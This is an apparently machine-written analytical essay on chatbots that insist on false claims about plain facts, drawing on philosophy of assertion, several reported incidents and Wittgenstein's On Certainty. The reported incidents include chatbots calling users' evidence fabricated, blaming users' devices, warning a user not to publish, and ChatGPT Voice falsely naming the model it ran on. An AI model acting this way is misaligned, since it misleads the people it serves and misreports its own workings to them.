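# When an AI system sincerely denies a plain fact: belief, failure of linguistic competence or malfunction

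## What does it mean for a chatbot to assert a falsehood sincerely?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. The first well-known one, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA of 1966, looked for keywords in what a person typed and replied by simple rules, most famously in the manner of a psychotherapist. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how writing tends to continue, and many people use them to look things up. They usually get plain questions right, but occasionally one denies a checkable fact, meaning a fact that an ordinary person can confirm within minutes from public sources or by looking. For example, it may name the wrong year or miscount the letters in a word, and sometimes it keeps to its answer after the user has corrected it.

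If a man was asked what year it was and insisted it was the year before last, people would wonder whether he believed it, had misunderstood the question, or had something wrong with him. People consider the same explanations when a chatbot denies a plain fact, but the explanations are harder to tell apart, partly because a chatbot produces sentences in an unfamiliar way and partly because philosophers disagree about whether those sentences assert anything.

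### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The program that runs the model picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The choice is often partly random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one minutes later.

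The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers run the model over vast amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model continuing "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", because those words most often come next in human writing. For the same reason, the model will complete a sentence about Frodo Baggins's return home with "the Shire", and nothing in this basic operation distinguishes a fact about the Moon from a fact about a novel.

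Shanahan insists on distinguishing a bare model from a chatbot, which is a system that engineers build around the model. He describes a simple system of his day that placed a short hidden script ahead of the user's question. The script introduced a clever and knowledgeable AI agent and showed it answering two easy questions correctly. The model then continued the script, as it would any other text. Companies still put hidden text, called system instructions, ahead of the conversation to set the chatbot's role and manner. These instructions may or may not give today's date.

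After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on human feedback. People judge sample answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer the judges preferred. According to *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024), the developers want fluent language, factual accuracy and no harmful output. Although accuracy is one of these aims, the training directly rewards answers that satisfy the judges.

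During a conversation, a chatbot's parameters ordinarily stay fixed, but the text in its context window changes. The context window is the limited stretch of text that the model can process at once, and it holds the system instructions, the user's messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies. Pantsar and Fabry call such exchanges path-dependent for this reason. If a chatbot names the wrong year in its first reply, that reply becomes part of the text it uses to produce the second.

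Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. If a model's cutoff falls in 2024 and someone asks it in 2026 what year it is, its parameters hold no record of the present date. If the system instructions give the date, the model will most likely repeat it. Otherwise, the most likely answer is a year that the training text describes as the present. Many chatbots can search the web, which adds fresh text to the context window, but the system may fail to request a search or fail to give an answer that fits the results. If the user objects that the year is 2026, the objection also enters the context window, but the earlier reply and what the model absorbed in training still influence the next answer. A wrong year can therefore have several causes, and the answer alone doesn't show which one produced it.

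### Assertion, sincerity and a working definition

To assert something is to put it forward as true. Stating and claiming are near synonyms. Not every meaningful sentence is an assertion. *Chatting with Bots*, by the philosophers Williams and Bayne (2024), gives the example of someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone and so asserts nothing about Chad.

A person asserts something sincerely when he believes what he says. Liars also make assertions, so a speaker can assert something without believing it, but asserting may still require having beliefs. Williams and Bayne quote a 1973 passage in which Bernard Williams ties the concept of assertion to deciding to say something that does or does not reflect what one believes. In Bernard Williams's view, a machine without beliefs makes "assertions" only in heavy scare quotes.

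If sincerity means saying what one believes, then calling a chatbot's false denial sincere assumes that the chatbot believes the falsehood, before anyone has looked at the evidence. Dropping the word "sincere" does not help much, because it marks a difference that matters whatever one thinks about machine belief. One chatbot says that the year is 2024, and nothing in its output suggests otherwise. Another says the same after writing, in the working text that many recent systems produce before they answer, that the date is in 2026 and that the user would prefer a different answer.

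As a working definition, this report therefore treats an assertion as sincere if it is put forward as true with no sign that the speaker believes it is false. Calling an AI system's assertion sincere in this sense does not imply that the system believes it. The definition covers both a system that believes the falsehood and one that has no beliefs at all, since a system without beliefs will show no sign of believing the opposite. The label is provisional, because someone may later find evidence in the logs that the system did hold the statement to be false.

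The claim that a chatbot's statements are "put forward as true" also needs some defence. A talking clock that runs slow announces the wrong time, and its announcements are consistent with one another, but hardly anyone would say that the clock has asserted a falsehood. If chatbots are like the clock, their false outputs are just wrong readings, and there are no sincere denials to explain.

### Do chatbots assert anything?

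Williams and Bayne see no serious reason to think that ELIZA could assert, but they think there is a real case that current chatbots can. Part of this case, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, is that fine-tuning for accuracy can give a model the function of producing true or informative sentences, whereas a model that has only been pre-trained may have no function beyond producing probable text. Chatbots also seem to switch between kinds of speech, such as asking questions, issuing warnings, quoting and playing. People treat these differently, and don't object, for example, to a false sentence in a short story they requested.

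Conduct also bears on whether a chatbot can assert something. Someone who asserts a claim takes on duties to defend it against reasonable challenges, give reasons for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. Williams and Bayne find that advanced chatbots do all this to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly. A chatbot that stubbornly denies a checkable fact defends its claim, stays consistent and may even offer reasons, but it does not retract. People also fail to retract unsupported claims and still count as asserting them, so this failure alone does not disqualify the chatbot. It does, however, make the behavioural evidence for assertion weakest in the cases at issue.

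Williams and Bayne consider four objections to all this, and take them seriously, but conclude that the objections show less than their supporters think.

According to the understanding objection, one cannot assert what one does not understand, and a system trained only on text cannot understand "red" or "sad". One reply is that understanding comes in degrees. A blind person partly understands "red" by knowing what follows from something being red, and concepts such as addition or permission seem to depend even less on the senses. Besides, many leading systems now process images and sound.

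According to the attitudes objection, an asserter must be able to believe and to intend. On this view, ants that happened to trace a sentence about Chad in the sand would not be saying anything. Williams and Bayne doubt that chatbots have full beliefs or intentions, but they cite experiments in which researchers found activity inside a model that tracked whether a statement was true. The researchers made the model treat false statements as true by altering that activity. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots probably have something "somewhat belief-like". Theories differ on how much more a belief requires.

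The mentalizing objection comes from Paul Grice's influential account, in which a speaker intends to produce a belief in the hearer, intends the hearer to recognise that intention, and intends the recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for believing. Language models' reasoning about other minds was brittle in the studies that Williams and Bayne cite. But children under three arguably cannot meet Grice's conditions either, and adults often get by with cruder methods in ordinary talk.

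The normativity objection, which Butlin and Viebahn have worked out in most detail, is to my mind the hardest to answer

Butlin and Viebahn hold that a speaker can make assertions only if others can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. This requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Chatbots may meet the first two conditions, since human judgements of their answers shape them in training. They fail the third, because nothing seems to be bad for a system that is not conscious and cares about nothing. Butlin and Viebahn compare chatbots to a thermometer that has a complaints button and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Nobody would call its readings assertions. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer also lacks the other abilities of a speaker, such as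 explaining its readings or switching to another way of speaking.

Other philosophers have looked for a compromise. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne say the comparison fits a general-purpose chatbot badly because no human stands behind the particular sentence. It fits a false denial even less well, since presumably nobody at the company thinks it is still 2024. Fintan Mallory proposes that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no real difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator.

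Williams and Bayne propose a middle category. A toddler who is asked what she did today may say "zoo!". She has some of what assertion requires, though only falteringly, so they call her a proto-asserter. They put current chatbots in the same category, without claiming that chatbots resemble toddlers in other ways. The proposal depends on whether assertion comes in degrees. Williams and Bayne quote Green and Michel, who hold that one has either promised or asserted something or one has not. Child development seems to favour Williams and Bayne here, since it is hard to believe that a child starts to assert on a particular afternoon.

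An utterance can be mistaken if it is a proto-assertion, but classifying it that way doesn't identify the kind of mistake. When a toddler points at a rhinoceros and says "dino!", she may be wrong about the animal or wrong about the word. Similarly, a chatbot that denies what year it is may be wrong about the year or about the meaning of the words it uses.

### Hallucination, confabulation and bullshit

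People commonly call plausible but false output from a language model "hallucination", whatever the cause. Pantsar and Fabry think this is a poor metaphor because a hallucination is a conscious perceptual experience, and there is no evidence that chatbots have such experiences. They also argue that producing a sentence is a kind of action rather than perception. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its GPT-4 report that the word could mislead, but continued to use it.

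Some journalists prefer "confabulation", which means filling a gap in memory without any intent to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry reply that people who confabulate in this sense seem to remember events from their own past, and a chatbot has no such past. The pseudonymous essayist Hilarius Bookbinder, in *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, also considers "delusion", which William James defined as a false opinion about a matter of fact. That word fits a stubborn denial fairly well, but it applies only if the chatbot has opinions. "Hallucination" has been used so much that it can serve as a label for the falsehood, provided nobody mistakes it for an explanation.

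Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) want to replace all these words with "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, a liar cares about the truth because he wants to lead others away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt also says that bullshit need not be false, in a passage that the linguistics blog Language Log reproduces in *ChatGPT is bullshit*.

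Hicks and his co-authors argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of what it produces, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they must be those that its design suggests, and it is designed to produce convincing text. They call output produced with this indifference soft bullshit, which involves no attempt to mislead anyone about the speaker's purposes. More tentatively, they suggest that because ChatGPT's task is to pass for a being with intentions and beliefs, it also produces hard bullshit, which does involve such an attempt.

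Pantsar and Fabry object to calling chatbot output either soft or hard bullshit. They argue that even the soft version implies that the program is engaged in a business and has an agenda, which it does not. The argument for hard bullshit, they say, confuses having intentions with being describable as if one had them. It then shifts from the chatbot to its developers, whose supposed wish to deceive is speculation. They prefer the term "factually incorrect", which does not liken the program to a human mind. In a 2025 reply summarised in Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan object that those who favour "bullshit" often criticise humanising language but use some themselves. They accept the metaphor as such, but think "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are better ones.

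Fisher (2024) argues in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that a language model can bullshit when it answers a factual question without first assessing the content for truth, but that it need not if it has suitable guardrails. Whether it bullshits therefore depends on how the particular system is made. That seems right, and it is the point that matters most for false denials. Few systems that developers fine-tune for accuracy and connect to a search engine can fairly be described as "designed only to be convincing". The description may still fit how such a system produced a given reply, if it never ran the search.

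### What remains to explain if the sceptics are right

If chatbots do not assert, or if everything they produce is bullshit, then the belief diagnosis fails as an account of the denial, because the false sentence does not express a belief. The system might still have beliefs. Many people think animals have beliefs even though they cannot assert anything, and human bullshitters certainly have them. Shanahan reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that a bare model has no means of checking its words against the world, and that a simple question-answering system built on it is no better off, although he allows that a richer system might one day merit talk of belief.

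Indifference to truth cannot explain the chatbot's falsehood, because by the sceptics' own account the same indifferent process produced the thousand correct answers before it. We still need to explain why this chatbot gave 2024 and not 2026, why it got the date wrong and the capital of Chad right, and why it did not change its answer when corrected. Pantsar and Fabry, who reject every mental metaphor, offer an explanation of this sort themselves. They think hardware faults and programming bugs are unlikely causes, and that training more probably failed to pick up the patterns needed for an accurate answer.

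If sceptics are right that no chatbot has mastered the practice of assertion, then chatbots lack that mastery even when they answer correctly, so the lack can't explain why one particular answer was wrong. Anyone who explains a false denial by a lack of linguistic competence therefore has to identify a narrower failure, such as a failure to use the word "year" correctly or to respond properly when asked to retract a claim.

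We can therefore distinguish five accounts of a false denial. On the belief diagnosis, the system takes the falsehood to be true, and this shapes what it says, infers and does across different tasks. On the competence diagnosis, the system does not use the words with their standard meaning, or does not respect what an assertion requires. On the malfunction diagnosis, the system or one of its parts has failed to do what people designed, trained or deployed it to do. In sycophancy, the system adjusts what it says to fit the user's apparent view or wishes, at the expense of truth. Deception is deliberately causing someone to believe something false, and a lie does this by asserting what the speaker takes to be false.

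## Which plain facts have deployed chatbots denied?

The best-known denials concern what year it is, who holds a public office and how a common word is spelled. Explaining such a denial requires knowing what the chatbot wrote, whether it could search the web at the time, and how it responded to evidence. Users and journalists have recorded these details unevenly.

### The current year

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model and could search the web, produced the first famous case in February 2023, within days of its launch as a limited preview. According to screenshots posted on Reddit, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, and the chatbot replied that the film, which had opened in December 2022, was not out yet. It correctly gave the date as 12 February 2023 but said this was before December 2022. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it said the year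 was 2022. The user's phone showed 2023, so the chatbot suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. It did not correct itself in the published exchange, and ended by asking the user to apologise or come back with a better attitude. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations, saying that long ones could confuse the model.

Google's Gemini 2.5 later made a similar mistake. In April 2025, someone using it for a programming task noticed that the model, in its working text, had described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to a faulty clock on the user's machine. According to the user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model apologised when asked about this and admitted "a complete error", but in the same reply it still described 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now".

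The most detailed case of a chatbot denying the current year involves Gemini 3, which Google released on 18 November 2025. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), which announced the release, reported that more than 650 million people used the Gemini app each month. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, had early access and tried the model the day before its release. He told it that the year was 2025, and it would not accept this. He wrote afterwards that it "kept inventing reasons" why he must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke.

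Karpathy then gave the model articles and images from 2025 as evidence, but it called them fake and accused him of making them with generative AI. It claimed that real Wikipedia entries were machine-made and listed supposed "dead giveaways". When he supplied results from a Google image search, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of forgery.

Karpathy later noticed that he had left the Google Search tool switched off. When he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted that he had been right. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) adds that it checked headlines, confirmed the date and apologised. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pre-training data ran only through 2024. Both outlets were retelling Karpathy's story, so they do not confirm it independently. But other users soon described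 similar behaviour in the released model, which sometimes treated the current date as part of a fiction even when its system instructions included the date.

Karpathy's set-up was unusual. He suspected that he had an early version with out-of-date system instructions, which may have given the model the wrong date or none at all, and he had not turned on the search tool, which ordinary users might well have had. Still, the model rejected the news in the articles he supplied, then accepted what was presumably much the same news when the search tool found it.

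### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country, as The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reported that day. Shortly before 9 a.m. New York time, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about the invasion and the capture, using the free, default versions because most people use those. It also asked Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces much of what Wired found.

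ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added, "The United States has not invaded Venezuela, and Nicolás Maduro has not been captured." It said that Maduro was still in power and suggested that the user might have been confused by sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or people mistaking sanctions and criminal charges for military action.

Perplexity told Wired that "the premise of your question is not supported by credible reporting or official records". It suggested that contrary claims came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios, and said that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) calls this answer technically accurate because of the date. That seems too generous, since Perplexity attached the date only to its claim that Maduro was president and gave no date when it denied the invasion.

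Wired asked Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, to comment. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, he writes that Claude and Gemini did not make the mistake, and that reputable news organisations had already reported the capture when Wired questioned the chatbots. The fact was only hours old, but anyone with a web browser could have checked it.

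Wired's test mainly shows how the chatbots answered a first question, not how long ChatGPT would have kept denying the fact if a user had cited a newspaper as evidence. Marcus tried a couple of hours later and found the problem gone. He guessed that OpenAI had quickly patched it. Readers commenting on Slashdot that afternoon also reported up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

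On 5 January the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University put Wired's question to ChatGPT again. This time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The version that Wired used had a training cutoff in September 2024, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so Columbia Journalism Review concludes that ChatGPT had probably not searched the web when Wired asked. Perplexity's spokesman told Wired that Perplexity had erred because its system flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computation to it.

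But the improvement was not uniform. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026) describes another test, published on the same day that the Tow Center got its correct answer. Gemini, Grok (the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI) and Perplexity all confirmed the capture. ChatGPT cited news reports of it but treated them as speculative. When asked whether the capture was the start of a US takeover, it answered "Not yet in the strict sense", which seems to assume the capture had happened. When the journalist then asked whether the operation was legal, it called the event fictitious and said that Donald Trump was not the sitting US president. It conceded the error only after the journalist corrected it.

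Republic World attributes these answers to GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, and gives its training cutoff as 31 August 2025. Trump had been back in office for seven months by then. If the attribution is right, the cutoff could explain why the chatbot did not know about the capture, but not why it denied that Trump was president. However, the article does not establish which model ChatGPT was running during the test, and the version Wired used had a cutoff before the 2024 election.

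The most stubborn recorded denial of the capture came almost four months later. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long exchange from April 2026 with what appears to be ChatGPT. The blogger had mentioned the capture in passing during a conversation about American foreign policy. The chatbot replied that Maduro was still in power. It argued that the seizure of a sitting president would have had consequences, such as emergency sessions at the United Nations, and that these had not occurred.

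The blogger responded by listing sources that had reported the capture, including CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR and the US Congressional Research Service. The chatbot rejected them all, suggesting that an AI search tool had fabricated the articles, that someone had vandalised Wikipedia or forged web pages, or that years of talk about removing Maduro had made a false report seem plausible. It accepted one criticism, that AI systems should express more uncertainty about recent events, but then repeated that there was no credible evidence of the capture. The blogger does not identify the model version or the tools it had, and apparently named the sources without getting the chatbot to open any of them.

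### The mayor of New York

Zohran Mamdani took office as mayor of New York City on 1 January 2026. On 22 April, the writer Abe Gurko was using ChatGPT to edit an essay that mentioned Mamdani as mayor. According to Gurko's account on a Times of Israel blog, reposted by In That Howling Infinite, ChatGPT interrupted the editing to say, "The current mayor of New York City is Eric Adams." When Gurko replied that Mamdani had been in office for more than a hundred days, ChatGPT repeated its claim, suggested that Gurko was confused and told him to check his sources.

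ChatGPT eventually conceded, grudgingly in Gurko's view. He then wrote an essay about the quarrel, had Claude edit it, and showed it to ChatGPT. ChatGPT again denied that Mamdani was mayor and warned him not to publish the essay, on the grounds that it wrongly assumed ChatGPT had made a mistake.

This is one person's angry and comic account. Gurko does not mention whether ChatGPT had access to search, and he does not make clear whether he showed it the finished essay in the same conversation or a new one. In a new conversation, ChatGPT might have had no record of its earlier concession.

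The blog In That Howling Infinite describes the same dispute about Mamdani, and an earlier one in which the chatbot took a month to accept that Sanae Takaichi was prime minister of Japan. On 22 May the blogger asked whether it had changed its mind about Mamdani. It answered that it had been wrong to deny with certainty that he was mayor. In a later message it partly withdrew this answer, saying that it had overcorrected by implying that it had evidence for the opposite view, and it never plainly stated who the mayor was.

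### The letters in "seventeen"

In September 2026, a user asked ChatGPT to count the e's in "seventeen", and it miscounted. The word contains four, and the user needed no outside source to show the error. The spelling of the word also does not change, unlike the year or the holder of an office.

The product in this case was ChatGPT Voice, the spoken version of the chatbot. Since July 2026 it had run on GPT-Live-1, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that this model handles the conversation and can delegate harder work, such as web search or deeper reasoning, to a stronger model in the background. At launch the stronger model was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI promised to replace it as newer ones came out.

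Husk, who makes popular videos of ChatGPT Voice failing at simple tasks, tried the "seventeen" question on launch day. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker*, reports that the model answered two. Another user found that the new model also miscounted the r's in "strawberry", a well-known test that most models could pass by then.

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a clip, posted by Husk on 13 September, in which he asked again. ChatGPT answered three. It told Husk that it was running on GPT-6 and that this was "pretty much" the smartest model available. It then spelled the word aloud correctly, letter by letter, and said that it had just named three e's. Husk objected that there were four, but the chatbot kept repeating its answer, even after he had pointed out for about the fifth time that its own spelling contained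 four. It eventually said "Alright" and fell silent. When Husk asked whether it now agreed, it replied, "No, it's still three."

An OpenAI employee explained to Husk online that ChatGPT Voice was still using the older GPT-Live-1, contrary to what it had told him, and had not passed his question to a more powerful model. Husk asked why it would not do so when a user was pressing it to check its answer, and the employee called this a "good point". Landymore reports nothing further from the exchange.

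The chatbot had therefore made two false statements in the same conversation. Anyone who can spell could correct the statement about the letters, but few users could have checked the one about the model, because nothing in the conversation showed which model they were using.

This incident has the best evidence for the denial itself, because there is a recording and the OpenAI employee who replied tried to explain the behaviour and did not dispute it. OpenAI was also promoting the product at the time, and its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) had offered the same model to outside developers three days before the clip appeared. According to TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’*, OpenAI plans to retire the older voice modes on 11 December, leaving Live as the only voice mode.

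### How common are such denials?

People share these exchanges because they are funny or alarming, so the exchanges don't show how often chatbots deny plain facts. A trial by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, gives a rough idea of how often denials occur among other errors.

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters routinely tested chatbot models on claims they were about to fact-check. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutrally phrased question that an ordinary reader might ask. The reporters put the question to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), and assessed the answers. After publishing the fact-check, they asked again to see whether the models would use it. They found 39 major errors in the first five months.

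In most of the errors that Full Fact describes, the chatbot accepted a falsehood rather than denied a fact. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. ChatGPT mistook a scene from a video game for footage of Israel's missile defences, and Grok said that a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia was in Tel Aviv. The models sometimes corrected themselves once the fact-check was online, as all three did with the Ryanair picture. In other cases the errors continued, and two Gemini models, for example, still treated an AI-generated image of Earth as genuine.

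The results do include denials. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, much as Gemini 3 had dismissed Karpathy's evidence. A case involving Grok is closer to Gurko's story. Full Fact asked Grok whether the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had banned Mamdani from the United Kingdom. Grok correctly answered no but attributed to Mamdani a remark he had not made. When Full Fact asked again after publishing its article, Grok dropped the remark and claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Gurko's account is easier to believe because another company's chatbot made the same false claim to professional fact-checkers.

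OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact had accessed the models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and OpenAI replied that this was not the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT. OpenAI also said it mattered that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. X did not respond to questions about Grok.

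These are reasonable objections to treating the 39 errors as a measure of what people see in the apps, where the same model may have different instructions and tools. The figure is also a count rather than a rate, and Full Fact asked about claims that had already misled people. The trial does suggest that when current models get such questions wrong, they accept a false claim far more often than they reject a true one. It is weaker evidence about whether models stick to their errors when challenged, because the reporters repeated their questions later but did not argue with the answers.

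The main incidents differ in whether the chatbot could search, in how it met contradiction and in how the dispute ended.

| Incident | Access to search | Response to contradiction | How it ended | What the incident shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot, February 2023: the year is 2022 | Yes | Blamed the user's phone, then the user's attitude | No concession in the published exchange | A chatbot with web search can still deny the year |
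| Gemini 3, November 2025: the year is not 2025 | Off at first, then on | Called articles and images fabricated | Accepted the date after searching | The same model rejected evidence from the user and accepted it from a search |
| ChatGPT, 3 January 2026: US forces have not captured Maduro | Available in the product, but probably not used | Wired's test shows mainly the first answer | Other users got correct answers within hours, though a test published on 5 January found a further denial | The same product can deny and confirm the same event within days |
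| ChatGPT, April 2026: Mamdani is not mayor (one person's account) | Not stated | Repeated the claim and told the user to check his sources | Conceded, then denied it again | A concession may not last |
| ChatGPT Voice, September 2026: "seventeen" has three e's | Available by delegation, but not used | Spelled the word correctly and repeated the wrong count | No concession | A chatbot can produce the evidence against its claim and still keep to the claim |

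## Is denying an obvious fact an ordinary mistake?

A man can be wrong about the population of Chad without worrying anyone, but if he is wrong about which town he lives in, his friends are more likely to call a doctor than to correct him. Wittgenstein (1969) tried to explain this difference in *On Certainty*, which is the source of the idea that someone who denies something obvious may be mentally disturbed or may not understand his own words.

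Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote the remarks in *On Certainty* in the last year and a half of his life, the final ones two days before he died in April 1951. They are first drafts, and he often puts a thought as a question or takes it back a line later. According to P. M. S. Hacker's new edition and translation (Wittgenstein, 2025), the original editors picked the remarks out of notebooks that also dealt with colour and with other people's minds. The remarks contain many useful distinctions but not a finished theory.

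### Moore's hands

The remarks respond to the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who wanted to answer sceptics about a world outside the mind. In "Proof of an External World" (1939), Moore held up his hands and said that here was one hand and here was another. In "A Defence of Common Sense" (1925), he had claimed to know for certain that the earth had existed long before his birth and that he had never been far from its surface.

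Wittgenstein did not doubt any of this, but he thought Moore was misusing the words "I know". Someone who says he knows how many building stones are in a pile can support his claim by adding that he has just counted them. Moore could not support his claim in a similar way, even by looking at his hands, because he was already as sure of having hands as of anything his eyes could show him.

Wittgenstein was interested in the role that Moore's examples play in other inquiries. A historian may check a story about Napoleon, but she doesn't check whether every report about him is a forgery. A chemist doubts many things during an experiment, but not that the apparatus is in front of her. Wittgenstein compares such propositions to hinges, which must stay fixed for a door to turn, and philosophers now call them hinges or basic certainties. People take them for granted in all inquiry, so anyone who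 denies one makes others doubt his understanding or his sanity.

People rarely reach these certainties by investigation. A child who hears that someone climbed a mountain many years ago also takes in that the mountain existed then, although nobody says so. Certainties can also change. One of Wittgenstein's favourite examples was that he had never been on the moon, and he wrote that our whole system of physics forbids us to believe that anyone has. His book came out in 1969, the year of the first Moon landing. He had allowed for this kind of change by comparing certainties to a riverbed, which guides the water but can itself shift.

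### When a false belief is not a mistake

In remark 66, Wittgenstein describes an ordinary mistake. He is quite sure of the date of a battle, but if he found a different date in a recognised work of history, he would change his mind without losing all faith in his judgement. He then imagines a man who gets his own age, address and home city wrong but speaks as confidently as anyone else. Wittgenstein says he would call it a mental disturbance, perhaps a passing one, rather than a mistake if a friend suddenly imagined that he had long been living somewhere he had not.

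In remark 74, Wittgenstein suggests a possible difference: "a mistake doesn't only have a cause, it also has a ground". Roughly, when someone makes a mistake, it "can be fitted into what he knows aright". A cause is whatever produced the false statement, such as a fever or a blow to the head. A ground is something that supports the statement. Hacker translates the German *Grund* as "reason", which makes the contrast clearer.

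Suppose a woman goes to the station to catch a train that stopped running last week. She has made a mistake. Her old timetable supports her belief, which fits with many true things she knows about trains and the way to the station. But if she insists that she took that train to work this morning, when she spent the morning in bed, it is hard to find anything she knows that would make sense of her claim. In Wittgenstein's own example, in remark 75, someone who wrongly thinks there is a table in front of him may be making a mistake, but probably not if he wrongly thinks he has used that table every day for months.

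This gives what we can call the grounds test: a false statement is a mistake if it has a ground and fits with what the speaker otherwise gets right. Wittgenstein put it only as a question, and he knew that circumstances can change the result. In remark 659 he says that if he told someone he had just had lunch, the listener might think he was lying or had briefly lost his wits, but would not think he was mistaken. He then objects that he might have fallen asleep after the meal without noticing and woken an hour later, in which case the statement would be a mistake.

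In remarks 80 and 81, Wittgenstein raises a separate worry, about understanding. He writes that "if I make certain false statements, it becomes uncertain whether I understand them". Here "certain" means "certain kinds of", as Hacker's edition of Wittgenstein makes explicit. Someone can misunderstand a timetable without casting doubt on his English. But if he looks at his own hand in good light and says he doesn't know whether it is a hand, it is natural to ask whether he knows what the word "hand" means.

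A speaker can also know the facts but use the wrong word for them. Wittgenstein recalls telling a companion that a branch had the typical shape of an elm's. The companion disagreed. When they later passed some ash trees, Wittgenstein said that these were the branches he had meant, and on hearing that they were ashes he replied, "I always meant ash when I said elm." He needed to learn which tree the English word names. There was nothing wrong with his eyesight or his mind, and further evidence about elms would not have helped him.

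The belief, competence and malfunction diagnoses of a chatbot's denial come from these remarks, though the match is not exact. In remark 72 Wittgenstein writes, "Not every false belief of this sort is a mistake." He is still willing to say that the disturbed friend has a false belief. We can therefore use the grounds test to judge whether a false statement looks like an ordinary mistake or something stranger, but not whether a chatbot has beliefs. A system that fails the test might have a false belief because something in it has malfunctioned.

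### Errors and irregularities

Near the end of his notes, Wittgenstein distinguishes a mistake for which, as it were, "a place is prepared in the game" from "a complete irregularity that happens as an exception". The game is a language-game, a practice of using words together with the activities around it, such as counting stones or telling people one's name. Such practices include ways of dealing with common mistakes. Someone who miscounts the stones can count them again, but there is no accepted way of correcting an adult who has been wrong about his own name all his life.

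Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *‘AI lost the prompt!’*, apply this distinction to AI output. In their terms, an error makes sense within shared language and people can correct it, while an irregularity violates a basic certainty. They say that none of the hundreds of published definitions and classifications of "AI hallucination" considers this distinction.

Wittgenstein mentions the existence of Australia among the things he believes, along with his having had great-grandparents. If a chatbot gives the wrong population for Australia, it makes an error, and a reader can look up the figure. If it says that Australia does not exist, a reader hardly knows how to start correcting it. An atlas would not settle the matter, since anyone who denies that Australia exists presumably already thinks the atlases are wrong.

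Ariso and Bannister want a better word than "hallucination". They discuss the strengths and weaknesses of the proposed alternatives and set out criteria for a replacement that would cover both errors and irregularities. They don't claim to settle which word is best. The phrase in their title seems to play on the British idiom "to lose the plot", which means to stop understanding what is going on or to stop behaving sensibly.

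The phrase describes irregularities fairly well but errors less well, since a person who gets a population figure wrong hasn't lost the plot. It also suggests that the system has lost track of what the user typed. That is doubtful for Gemini 3, which answered Andrej Karpathy's evidence about the year piece by piece.

Ariso and Bannister's central argument is that users find irregularities entirely incomprehensible. Meaningful language depends on basic certainties, and a system that violates them creates what they call a "grammatical gap" between its output and the user. They use "grammar" in Wittgenstein's wide sense. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard explain in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* that this includes all the conditions that make talk intelligible, not just rules of syntax.

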